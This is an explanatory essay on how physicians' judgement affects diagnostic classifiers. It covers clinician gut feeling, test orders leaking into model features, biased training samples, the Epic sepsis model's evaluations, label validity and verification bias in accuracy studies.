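Some diagnostic rules already include a physician's opinion. The Wells score, which estimates how likely it is that a patient has a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), gives 3 of its 12.5 possible points if the physician thinks an embolism is at least as likely as any other diagnosis. A total above 4 counts as "likely".

Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a similar rule for serious infection in children. It clears a child only if the clinician has no gut feeling that something is wrong and the child has no shortness of breath, no temperature above 39.5°C and, if aged between 1 and 2.5, no diarrhoea. The rule has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 87%. Part of that accuracy comes from the clinician, so a phone app that left out the gut feeling would be a different rule with unknown accuracy.

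The Flemish study *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* gives a rough estimate of how much gut feeling adds to a doctor's clinical assessment. Among children whom doctors had judged not to be seriously ill, doctors were 25.5 times as likely to have a gut feeling that something was wrong if the child had a serious infection than if the child did not. The 95% confidence interval for this likelihood ratio is wide, from 7.9 to 82, because there were so few missed cases.

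The recorded symptoms, signs and parental worries explained only about a third of the variation in gut feeling. The rest may be knowledge that nobody wrote down, or it may be noise. Gut feeling was about as informative in junior doctors as in senior ones, but the later hospital study *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* found it less useful when it came from trainees. In that study, a clinician's sense that the child would be fine was a better guide than the sense that something was wrong.

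Neither study compared physicians with a trained model, but a study of sepsis in adults did. Knack, Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis*, asked 59 emergency physicians to rate how likely sepsis was, from 0 to 100, fifteen minutes after a critically ill patient arrived. Of 2,484 assessments, 275 were of patients who later left hospital with a diagnosis of sepsis.

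The physicians' marks had an AUROC of 0.90. Four standard scores had AUROCs of 0.66 or 0.67, and a model that the researchers trained on the data available at 15 minutes reached 0.84. Waiting until 60 minutes, when more data had come in, made no real difference. *More than a Feeling* (2024), from the emergency medicine podcast The SGEM, argues that sepsis tools need comparing with clinical judgement before hospitals adopt them widely, and these results are a good reason to agree.

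The gap between 0.90 and 0.84 may overstate the physicians' private information. The model was fairly simple and had only 275 cases to learn from, and a larger one might have found more in the same data. The outcome was also a diagnosis that hospital doctors had written down, and an emergency physician who suspects sepsis early may influence what they write.

It is also unclear how far the result extends to other patients. First10EM's *Gestalt is better than decision tools for identifying sepsis* notes that the study took place in a four-bed resuscitation area at a single hospital. Physicians there give a few very sick people their full attention, unlike physicians dealing with a crowded waiting room.

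### Knowing more and still missing heart attacks

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) provides the best evidence against relying on physicians, but it also found that they had information that was not in the data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer examined 246,265 emergency visits to a leading US hospital. They trained a model on 16,405 recorded characteristics to predict which patients would turn out to need treatment if tested for a blocked heart artery, then compared its predictions with the physicians' decisions about whom to test.

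Physicians tested many patients who had little to gain. In the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, 1% of tests led to treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. But physicians tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest-risk fifth, where the cutoffs for the fifths were based on the predicted risks of tested patients.

These disagreements do not show who was right. The physicians could see the patient and the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, which the model could not. The model's predictions implied that testing the high-risk patients physicians had not tested would have produced 2,738 positive results, ten times as many as the physicians' own tests did. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider this implausible. The physicians had often had a good reason not to test. When the ECG was added for patients who had one, the predicted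 risk fell for 97.5% of them, including every one of the highest-risk untested patients.

But physicians sometimes lacked such extra knowledge. Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at the untested patients' outcomes over the next 30 days. In the highest-risk group, only 0.15% of the untested, 15.6% had a major cardiac event or died. Under common clinical rules, physicians should consider a test when this risk is above 2%.

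The physicians might have recognised the danger but judged these patients too frail for treatment. Even then, they would normally have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless. Among high-risk patients who had neither an ECG nor further testing, the rate of cardiac events and deaths was still 4.3%.

The researchers also used the fact that some shifts test more patients than others, so a patient's chance of being tested depends partly on when they arrive. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were about a third less likely to die over the following year than those who arrived during the shifts that tested least. Patients as a whole showed no clear benefit. This comparison is the closest the study comes to an experiment, but it assumes the shifts did not differ in some other way that helped high-risk patients in particular.

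Physicians seem to have made these errors partly because they neglected many weaker clues. The model that best matched their decisions used 49 variables, while the best model of the actual test results needed 224. They seem to have used the 49 fairly sensibly, but they gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. The same physicians could therefore be right about what they saw on an ECG while misjudging what was in the record. A hospital that replaced them with the model would have lost their ECG readings, but if it ignored the model, it would have kept missing patients whose danger was visible in the data.

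### Haematologists against a model that saw less

In the bleeding study, physicians' decisions could affect the outcomes. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (Kim, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem because its outcome is whether a genetic test finds a disease-related mutation in patients with a known or suspected blood cancer. A physician's guess cannot change whether a patient has the mutation, and every patient in the comparison had the test.

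The researchers trained a model on 3,472 earlier test orders and ran it live at Stanford. Before each new result arrived, they asked the haematologist who had ordered the test to estimate the probability that it would be positive. The AUROC was 0.77 for the model, 0.78 for the ordering haematologists and 0.72 for a separate group of haematologists. The model used only structured data, while the haematologists could also draw on clinic notes, pathology reports and meetings with patients.

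The ordering haematologists knew relevant things that the model did not. When a haematologist reviewed some of the largest disagreements, part of the explanation was that the model had no access to outside records or free text, which contained the results of earlier mutation tests. The ordering haematologists may have lost this advantage elsewhere, for example by being too confident, since many of their estimates were above 90%. The comparison also does not rule out a benefit from the extra information, because the 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.66 to 0.87 for the model and 0.68 to 0.86 for the ordering haematologists) and either could be appreciably better.

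If the haematologist and the model each have information that the other lacks, combining their estimates should help. Averaging the ordering haematologist's estimate with the model's gave a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.36 for the haematologist alone and 0.26 for an average of two haematologists. The intervals overlap, so this is only suggestive. Showing haematologists the model's estimate had much less effect. Where the model and the ordering haematologist had disagreed, haematologists changed their own estimates in only 20% of cases, and never from one side of 50% to the other.

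### Notes, sound and video

The physicians had information the models lacked partly because the developers had not been able to connect all the existing records, which included the earlier mutation tests and the ECGs in the heart attack study.

Free text can close some of this gap, as in the sepsis model by Brann and colleagues that reads triage nurses' notes. But Mullainathan and Obermeyer left physicians' notes out of their model because physicians may finish them after the visit. A model trained on such notes may appear to predict a diagnosis the physician has already written down, and it would lose this advantage in real use, when the note does not exist yet.

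Audio and video recordings could capture information that rarely reaches the notes. Audio would include the patient's remark about his pigeons, if the conversation lasted long enough for him to make it. Video could show how ill somebody looks. *Deep Learning for Identification of Acute Illness and Facial Cues of Illness* pursues this idea, on the grounds that clinicians use patients' faces and posture to form an overall impression. Recordings would still miss what a physician learns by touch, such as whether an abdomen is rigid.

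A hospital can test how much of the physician's knowledge additional data, such as notes or video, would replace. Alur and colleagues point out that the features in ExpertTest can be reduced to a single number, a particular model's prediction. A hospital could therefore pair patients whose risk is nearly the same according to its classifier, and check whether physicians who have not seen that risk can tell which of the two is ill. It could then add the new data to the classifier and repeat the test. If the physicians' advantage disappears, and there were enough pairs to detect one, the new data probably contain what the physicians had been using. The physicians would have to record their opinions separately, as they did in the sepsis study, and the hospital would have to establish the outcome in the same way for every patient, including those nobody thought were ill.

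## How physicians' judgement enters the data a classifier learns from

A classifier can benefit from what a physician notices even if nobody writes it down. A physician who thinks a patient looks septic orders a blood culture, and the order appears in the record long before the result does. If the order is one of the classifier's features, it provides a strong hint about what the physician thought. A model that supposedly leaves out clinical expertise may therefore depend on it, and a hospital that plans to run the model without the physician needs to know this.

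Physicians' judgement enters the data in three main ways. The tests they order reveal what they suspect, their decisions determine which patients the dataset contains, and the treatment they give changes the outcomes the model learns to predict.

### What a test order reveals

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "clinician-initiated data" for records that exist because a clinician chose to act, such as prescriptions, referrals and any test that is not routine for that kind of patient. The result of a test is not clinician-initiated, because it measures the patient's body. A white blood cell count that a doctor orders at 3 a.m. therefore gives a model both the number of cells and the fact that a doctor wanted to know it at that hour.

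A classifier can achieve an impressive score using only whether a physician ordered a test. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, and that physicians order the test for 40 of the ill patients and 95 of the 950 healthy ones. A program that flags every patient with an order has 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity and an AUROC of 0.85, although it contains no medical knowledge and does not use the test result.

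Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, looked for this effect in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 272 common laboratory tests, they examined what best predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. Merely having had the test was associated with survival for 233 of them. For most of these, patients who had the test were less likely to survive, but for 22, including cholesterol and other tests that doctors order at routine check-ups, they were more likely to.

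They then compared how well each test's result and its timing worked as predictors, with timing meaning the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing was a better predictor than the result for 118 of those tests.

Physicians' judgement can enter the data through the timing of a test, such as a white blood cell count. Among patients with a normal count at 4 a.m., 85.4% were alive three years later. Among patients tested at 4 p.m., 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count were alive three years later. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so even a normal result at that hour was a worse sign than an abnormal result in the afternoon.

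The hour of a test also reflects things other than a doctor's suspicion. Early-morning tests mostly involve people who are already in hospital, and Agniel and colleagues found that the setting explained some but not all of the effect. Clinic and laboratory schedules probably matter too. So the 118 tests show that a record contains a lot of information about how staff treated the patient, and the doctor's suspicion is only part of it.

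### Predicting deaths from the bill

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained models without any test results, using 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals. The models received basic facts about the patient and the admission, plus the charges from the first calendar day. For one heart attack patient, the charges included aspirin, heparin and two tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. These charges showed that somebody had ordered the troponin tests, but did not include the results.

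The researchers compared these models with published ones that used full electronic records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory data.

| Outcome | AUROC, billing records | AUROC, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with full records may get much of their accuracy by "looking over clinician's shoulders". This is plausible, but the table doesn't prove it, because two models can rank patients about equally well while using different information, and the full-record models may have relied mainly on measurements. The gap is also larger than it looks, since given one patient who died and one who survived, the billing model ranks the pair wrongly 11% of the time and the full-record model 5%.

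The comparison is rough, however, because the billing models had several handicaps. A patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. contributed only half an hour of charges, while the full-record models had 24 hours of data. The full-record models also came from only two hospitals and were tuned separately for each.

The experiment shows that a model can predict hospital deaths with an AUROC of 0.89 without any measurement of the patient's body. A similar AUROC for another model is therefore weak evidence that that model detects illness independently of the staff. The researchers suggest that a model should beat their results before anyone uses it to guide decisions about individual patients.

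### Who gets into the dataset

Even when developers exclude physicians' orders from a classifier's features, physicians may still determine which patients are in the data. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* (Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, 2024) describes the Sepsis ImmunoScore, the first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis that the US regulator authorised. Its 22 features are age, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which appears to record a clinician's opinion, but the study included only patients for whom a clinician had suspected an infection and ordered a blood culture.

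In the hospitals that tested the finished tool, 21.6% of these patients had sepsis within 24 hours. In a later study of adults at four US health systems, which had no such entry condition, 3.3% had sepsis at any point during their visit. Clinicians had already done much of the sorting of patients by risk before the tool produced its first score.

This affects what a score means. Patients with sepsis were 8.3 times as likely as the others to fall into the tool's highest risk category. If 21.6% of patients have sepsis, someone in that category has about a 70% chance of having it. If a hospital ran the tool on everybody and 3.3% had sepsis, the same ratio would make that chance about 22%. The ratio would probably change too, because most patients without sepsis would no longer be people a clinician had suspected of having an infection.

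Selection can also happen when researchers require complete records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services. Severely ill patients had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest patients, and medication orders on about seven times as many. A dataset limited to patients with many results will therefore contain too many sick people. Training only on patients whom physicians chose to test causes a related problem, which helps explain why Mullainathan and Obermeyer's heart model gave implausibly high risks for untested patients.

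### When treatment changes the outcome

In the 1990s, a US project trained models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the models, which consisted of rules people could read, included the misleading rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

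The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. But if a hospital had used this pattern to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the intensive care that kept asthmatic patients' death rate low.

Suppose that 30% of asthmatic patients would die if sent home but only 8% die in intensive care, while 11% of other patients die under their usual treatment. The data contain the 8% and the 11%, but not the 30%, because nobody sent the asthmatic patients home. A model that fits the data perfectly will therefore rank asthmatic patients as safer than the others.

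Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the mistake, since doctors there treat asthma in the same way. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that predicting these patterns even raises such a model's measured accuracy. He considers the model good for a health insurer, who presumably wants to know what will happen under usual care, but thinks it needs repair before anybody uses it to choose treatment.

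The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could inspect in this way. The team could have corrected them for asthma but could not have known what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive care. So the team chose a simpler model, logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma was protective, but the team could see the number responsible and change it.

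When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 of the patients, it found the asthma pattern again. It also gave a lower risk to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. Correcting the model also depends on clinical judgement, because somebody with medical knowledge has to notice such patterns.

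Treatment can affect the data a diagnostic classifier learns from if the labels depend on events after the patient arrives. For example, if a physician treats an infection early and the patient's organs never fail, the patient may never meet the criteria for sepsis. A model trained on enough such cases could learn that similar patients are at low risk. This problem mainly affects models that predict future events, because treatment cannot change which disease a patient had on arrival.

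### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US company that makes hospital record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Its inputs included whether a patient was on antibiotics, which clinicians often give because they already suspect an infection.

Researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model in 2021, using close to 40,000 stays at their own hospital. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUROC of 0.63, compared with Epic's figures of 0.76 to 0.83. The model sent alerts for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.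 Epic disputed the study. According to the university, one explanation for the difference in AUROC is that Epic had built the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested that idea on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They looked for the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, which was an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (which can show that tissues are short of oxygen). In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. They then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later predictions.

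| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than chance, and neither is a positive predictive value of 5%, since about 5% of patients chosen at random would also have sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, suggests that some of the model's data encode, perhaps unintentionally, clinicians' suspicion that a patient has sepsis.

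The drop may also have occurred because less information exists early in a stay. Septic patients had a median of 22 orders in the record when clinicians first acted, compared with 79 when the patients met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, suggests that dependence on orders explains some of the Epic model's drop, but perhaps less than half.

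The scoring method may also explain some of it. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score up to the cutoff, and an early cutoff leaves fewer chances for a high one. Patients who never had sepsis or any of these orders presumably kept their scores for the whole stay. This difference would lower the AUROC of both models. Still, the Epic model gave clinicians little useful warning before they acted.

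### The revised version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi in one emergency department, where the new version had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the original.

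*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The updated model's AUROC before patients met the sepsis criteria ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. When the researchers discarded every prediction made after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, it was still 0.80 to 0.90. For the cases the model caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the health system. This is strong evidence that the updated model does more than repeat what clinicians have already noticed. But false alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

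The study's label required a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis every clinician missed counted as healthy. The results therefore show that the model can detect sepsis earlier than clinicians, but not that it can detect cases they would have missed, which matters if no physician judges the case. Clinicians also received the model's alerts, which could lead them to order a culture and antibiotics and so help create the label that made the alert correct. Wong and colleagues think this effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change when the new version of the model replaced the old one.

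To avoid the influence of alerts, Dutta and colleagues ran the model silently on 198,494 visits in Massachusetts. They report no significant loss of accuracy before clinicians recognised sepsis, but their detailed results are more mixed. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUROC stayed at 0.89 when they discarded predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics. This is almost inevitable, because they already dated the onset of sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics under that definition.

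When Dutta and colleagues discarded predictions made after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell to 0.75. This drop is hard to interpret because a summary measure of positive predictive value rose at the same time, which suggests that the mix of patients had changed. The most informative result uses a definition that dates sepsis from signs of inflammation and organ failure. Under that definition, they found only a small decrease when they excluded predictions made after orders for cultures and antibiotics.

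Measured accuracy also depends on whether predictions are evaluated once per patient or every hour. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without local training on 31,951 stays. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, which for patients with sepsis meant the highest score in the eight hours before onset. During the stay, however, nobody knows which eight hours those will be. When the researchers instead checked every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one.

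Wong and Dutta also scored individual predictions and got better results, with AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within the next 4 to 12 hours. Local training may account for part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also averaged separate results for each hour of the stay, so the tendency of sepsis to appear early did not raise their model's score.

### Smuggled expertise

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied fire commanders, uses the term "smuggled expertise" for presenting a system as a replacement for experts when experts have done part of its work without credit. This is part of his broader complaint, as summarised by the knowledge-management company Lucidea, that many AI developers dismiss or misunderstand human expertise. The original Epic model fits the description fairly well. Anyone who quoted its AUROC of 0.87 as proof that software can detect sepsis would have been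 giving the software credit for suspicions that doctors and nurses had already acted on.

One reply is that learning from experts is legitimate. Medical students do it, and nobody discounts their knowledge for that reason. Goldberg's models also learned from clinicians, and they outperformed them. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues accept that a model which quantifies a risk the clinician already suspects is "still valuable". A hospital could use such a model to plan staffing. It could also compare the model's output with that of a model that reads scans, and review any patient whom the scan model rates as high risk but whose doctors are acting as though the risk were low.

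A classifier can work without a physician if it acquired the expertise it needs in training. One trained on thousands of radiologists' readings, for example, can still use what it learned when no radiologist reads the new scan. But some classifiers also depend on an expert's judgement about each new patient. If a model relies on blood culture orders, someone must first suspect an infection and order the culture.

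### What changes when the physician leaves

In the earlier example, a program that flagged everyone with a test order had an AUROC of 0.85. If the hospital removes the physicians and nobody orders the test, the program flags no one. If the hospital orders the test for everybody, the program flags all 1,000 patients. Its AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, although the software and the patients have not changed.

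A real model would lose less, because it also uses measurements. But missing data can make it dangerously underestimate risk. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data recorded blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, as zero if staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. Their model predicted a lower risk for these patients. This was sensible as long as a doctor had seen the patient and found no reason to order the test. Without a doctor, the test might be missing for very sick patients too, and the model would also predict a lower risk for them.

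A model can also overestimate risk. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test for a dangerous condition, gets a normal result and rules the condition out. A model that relies on the fact that the test was ordered may continue to report a high risk. If the doctor then orders more tests to find out why, the record changes again and no longer resembles the data the model learned from. So the inputs can shift even when the software only gives advice.

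They can also differ between hospitals that all have plenty of doctors. In Wong and colleagues' study, the cutoff score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that doctors' differing habits could explain why models need retraining at each hospital. But patients also differ, and the original Epic model did worse where sepsis, multiple illnesses and cancer were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

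The accuracy of a classifier that uses data clinicians chose to collect may therefore not carry over to a setting without clinicians. How much it changes will depend on which features the classifier uses. Software that examines photographs from routine eye screening should be much less affected, because those photographs are taken whether or not anyone suspects disease.

### Scoring only the predictions made before clinicians act

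Kamran and colleagues' method can serve as a general check on a classifier that makes repeated predictions:

1. List the actions that show a clinician suspects the disease, such as ordering a particular test or starting treatment.
2. Find the first such action for each patient and discard all later predictions.
3. Recalculate the AUROC, sensitivity and positive predictive value.
4. Repeat this with a comparison model that uses no clinician-initiated data. If its accuracy falls just as far, the likelier cause is the shortage of early data.

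The check needs a label that does not depend on the listed actions. If the label does depend on them, as it did on cultures and antibiotics in Dutta and colleagues' study, the cutoff may remove almost nothing and the model will pass automatically. The label should also include patients whom clinicians missed, which usually means reviewing a sample of records from untreated patients.

A model that passes the check can predict sepsis before the first order on the list, but clinicians have usually influenced the data by then. The revised Epic model still uses nurses' assessments, medication and procedures. It also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, which somebody has to order. For this reason, Wong and colleagues had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. To test how the model would perform without physicians, a hospital would have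 to collect the same measurements from every patient on a fixed schedule, regardless of what anyone suspected, and run the model on those data alone.

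## Validity: whether the output means what it is taken to mean

Suppose a hospital collects the same measurements from every patient, and its classifier gives one patient a 50% chance of disease. Anyone who takes this to mean that the patient is as likely to be ill as not assumes that the training labels record the disease itself, or something close to it, and that the patients in the published tests resemble the hospital's own. They also assume that the model relies on signs of disease rather than on something that happened to accompany it where the developers collected their data, and that probabilities that were accurate there are also accurate at this hospital.

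An output is valid if it means what its users take it to mean in the patients they use it on. A classifier's output can be invalid even when its published AUROC is excellent.

### What the label records

Developers take labels from whatever source they have, and each source has its own ways of labelling an ill patient as healthy.

| Source of the label | What it records | How it can miss disease |
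|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | Disease in the tissue sampled | The needle misses the tumour, or the pathologist misreads the slide |
| Follow-up | Disease that shows itself within a set period | The period is too short, or the patient goes elsewhere |
| Expert panel | What specialists conclude from the file | The file lacks the decisive fact, or the specialists share a blind spot |
| Billing codes | What a clinician diagnosed and entered | The clinician missed the disease or did not enter it |

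Biopsy is usually the best of these, but somebody still has to read the slide. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases on four tasks, such as telling benign from malignant tissue during an operation. Without AI help, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For the cases they disagreed on, a label would depend partly on who read the slide.

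When diagnoses are checked by follow-up, the length of follow-up affects how accurate a test appears. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, cite a review of MRI for early multiple sclerosis in which average follow-up ranged from 7 months to 14 years. Shorter follow-up made MRI look more sensitive and less specific. Presumably the patients who got worse quickly had the clearest signs of disease on their scans, and patients with positive scans who got worse only after follow-up ended were counted as false positives.

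An expert panel's label depends on the question the panel answers. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, used CT scans to confirm abnormalities on chest X-rays, but their radiologists counted an abnormality only if they thought it was also reasonably visible on the X-ray. A patient with a 5 mm nodule was counted as having none. This is a fair test of the software, which cannot find what the X-ray does not show, but it means that the 77% sensitivity for nodules and masses is the share of visible ones the software found, not the share of all those the patients had.

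For sepsis, which has no agreed test, researchers usually apply a formal definition to the record. The choice of definition can greatly affect a classifier's measured performance. Dutta and colleagues tried three definitions on the same patients, and the revised Epic model's AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, a systematic review, adds that such labels can be circular. The definition is a set of rules about vital signs and laboratory results, and the classifier receives the same data. In the worst case, it only reproduces the definition. One team avoided this by asking clinicians to label the cases. The clinicians agreed very well, but they labelled whole days, while automated labels usually give the hour.

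A label can also be accurate but come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centres, using descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8) before the patient met Sepsis-3, a definition that many developers use as their label. A classifier that identified Sepsis-3 onset perfectly and prompted treatment at that moment would therefore do so, on average, seven hours later than these clinicians would have started it.

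All eight patients had sepsis, so the survey doesn't show how many patients without sepsis the same clinicians would have treated. Some of their seven-hour lead may come from a low threshold for treatment, which would also give some patients unnecessary antibiotics. A model that warned well before onset could also match the clinicians' timing. Still, "predicts sepsis" and "tells you when to treat sepsis" are separate claims, and the usual label supports only the first.

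### A model that learns to agree with doctors

Billing codes are the cheapest labels to obtain and probably the least direct evidence of disease. Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026) chose them deliberately in *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, training a model on 508,524 primary care visits by people aged 65 and over to predict which of 669 diagnoses the clinician would record. Definitive labels for so many conditions would have been impossible to get, and the pooled judgement of many clinicians is often better than that of one.

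The AUROC averaged 0.90 across the diagnoses and reached 1.00 for high blood pressure, a long-term condition that a clinic has usually recorded before. When the researchers removed past diagnoses from the features, the average fell to 0.65. Much of the model's accuracy therefore seems to come from earlier clinicians' conclusions, and the model would probably be far less useful for a patient with no recorded history.

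Ten clinicians then reviewed 799 visits without knowing whether the list of diagnoses came from a model or from the clinician who had seen the patient. They found about 0.3 more wrong or missing diagnoses per visit on the main model's lists. The researchers had decided in advance to treat the lists as equivalent if the difference was less than one. That margin is rather generous, because the median visit had only one such disagreement.

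Streiffer and colleagues do not claim that any of this proves the diagnoses were right. They warn that the model may inherit clinicians' tendency to overlook delirium, heart failure and depression in older people.

### When only suspected patients get the reference test

Even a perfectly accurate biopsy gives misleading results if a study performs it only on patients who already looked ill. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and that a classifier flags 80 of the ill patients and 90 of the healthy ones. To measure the classifier's accuracy properly, a researcher needs a biopsy from all 1,000 patients, including the 830 the classifier cleared, and few hospitals would agree to that. The table shows what the researcher would find under two cheaper arrangements.

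| Who gets which test | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody has a biopsy | 80% | 90% | 36 |
| All flagged patients and a tenth of the cleared ones have a biopsy, and the study drops the rest | 98% | 47% | 36 |
| Flagged patients have a biopsy, and cleared ones get a brief follow-up that finds 5 of the 20 missed cases | 94% | 90% | 147 |

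Dropping most of the cleared patients causes partial verification bias. It removes most of the classifier's missed cases, so measured sensitivity rises, and most of the healthy patients it cleared correctly, so measured specificity falls. With the brief follow-up, 15 ill patients are recorded as healthy and therefore count as correctly cleared. This differential verification bias makes the classifier look better than it is here.

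The last column is the odds of a flag among ill patients (80 to 20) divided by the odds of a flag among healthy ones (90 to 810). Researchers like it because it combines sensitivity and specificity in one number. But it stays at 36 under partial verification, so anyone who relies on it alone can miss the problem completely.

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, looked for these effects in 487 studies of diagnostic tests, from physical signs to scans. They calculated relative diagnostic odds ratios, which compare studies that have a design flaw with studies of the same test without it. The ratio was 1.6 for differential verification and 1.1 for partial verification. Both confidence intervals include 1, the value for no effect, but the pattern fits the example.

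Selective testing is common in research on diagnostic AI. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* (2026), a review of tests for thyroid nodules, found it to be the most frequent source of bias, because pathologists generally examined only nodules that surgeons had removed. According to the review, the AI results are therefore likely to be optimistic for the patients doctors need to sort. In breast screening, only 7 of the 13 studies in the meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026) checked women with negative screens against a cancer registry. Without that check, a breast with a cancer that both the radiologist and the software missed may be recorded as healthy.

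*Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria* (2026), a study of heart disease in children, shows a practical remedy, although it did not test AI. Every child with a positive screen had a full heart ultrasound, as did a random sample of the children with negative screens. The researchers estimated the disease status of the rest statistically. In the example above, each cleared patient who had a biopsy would count as ten, which recovers the true 80% and 90%. This works only if the sample is random, because if doctors choose the cleared patients who worry them most, those patients don't represent the rest.

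### Clear cases against healthy controls

At a prevalence of 2%, a researcher has to recruit about 5,000 patients to find 100 who are ill. Recruiting 100 people with a known diagnosis and 100 healthy volunteers is much cheaper. Pavlou and colleagues note that developers of image classifiers still typically start with this kind of case-control study.

Testing a classifier only on severely ill patients and healthy volunteers makes its task too easy. If the ill patients come from intensive care and the healthy ones are students having a routine X-ray, a pneumonia classifier never has to tell pneumonia from heart failure. Severe cases raise sensitivity because they are easier to detect, and healthy volunteers raise specificity because they have few other conditions that could cause a false alarm.

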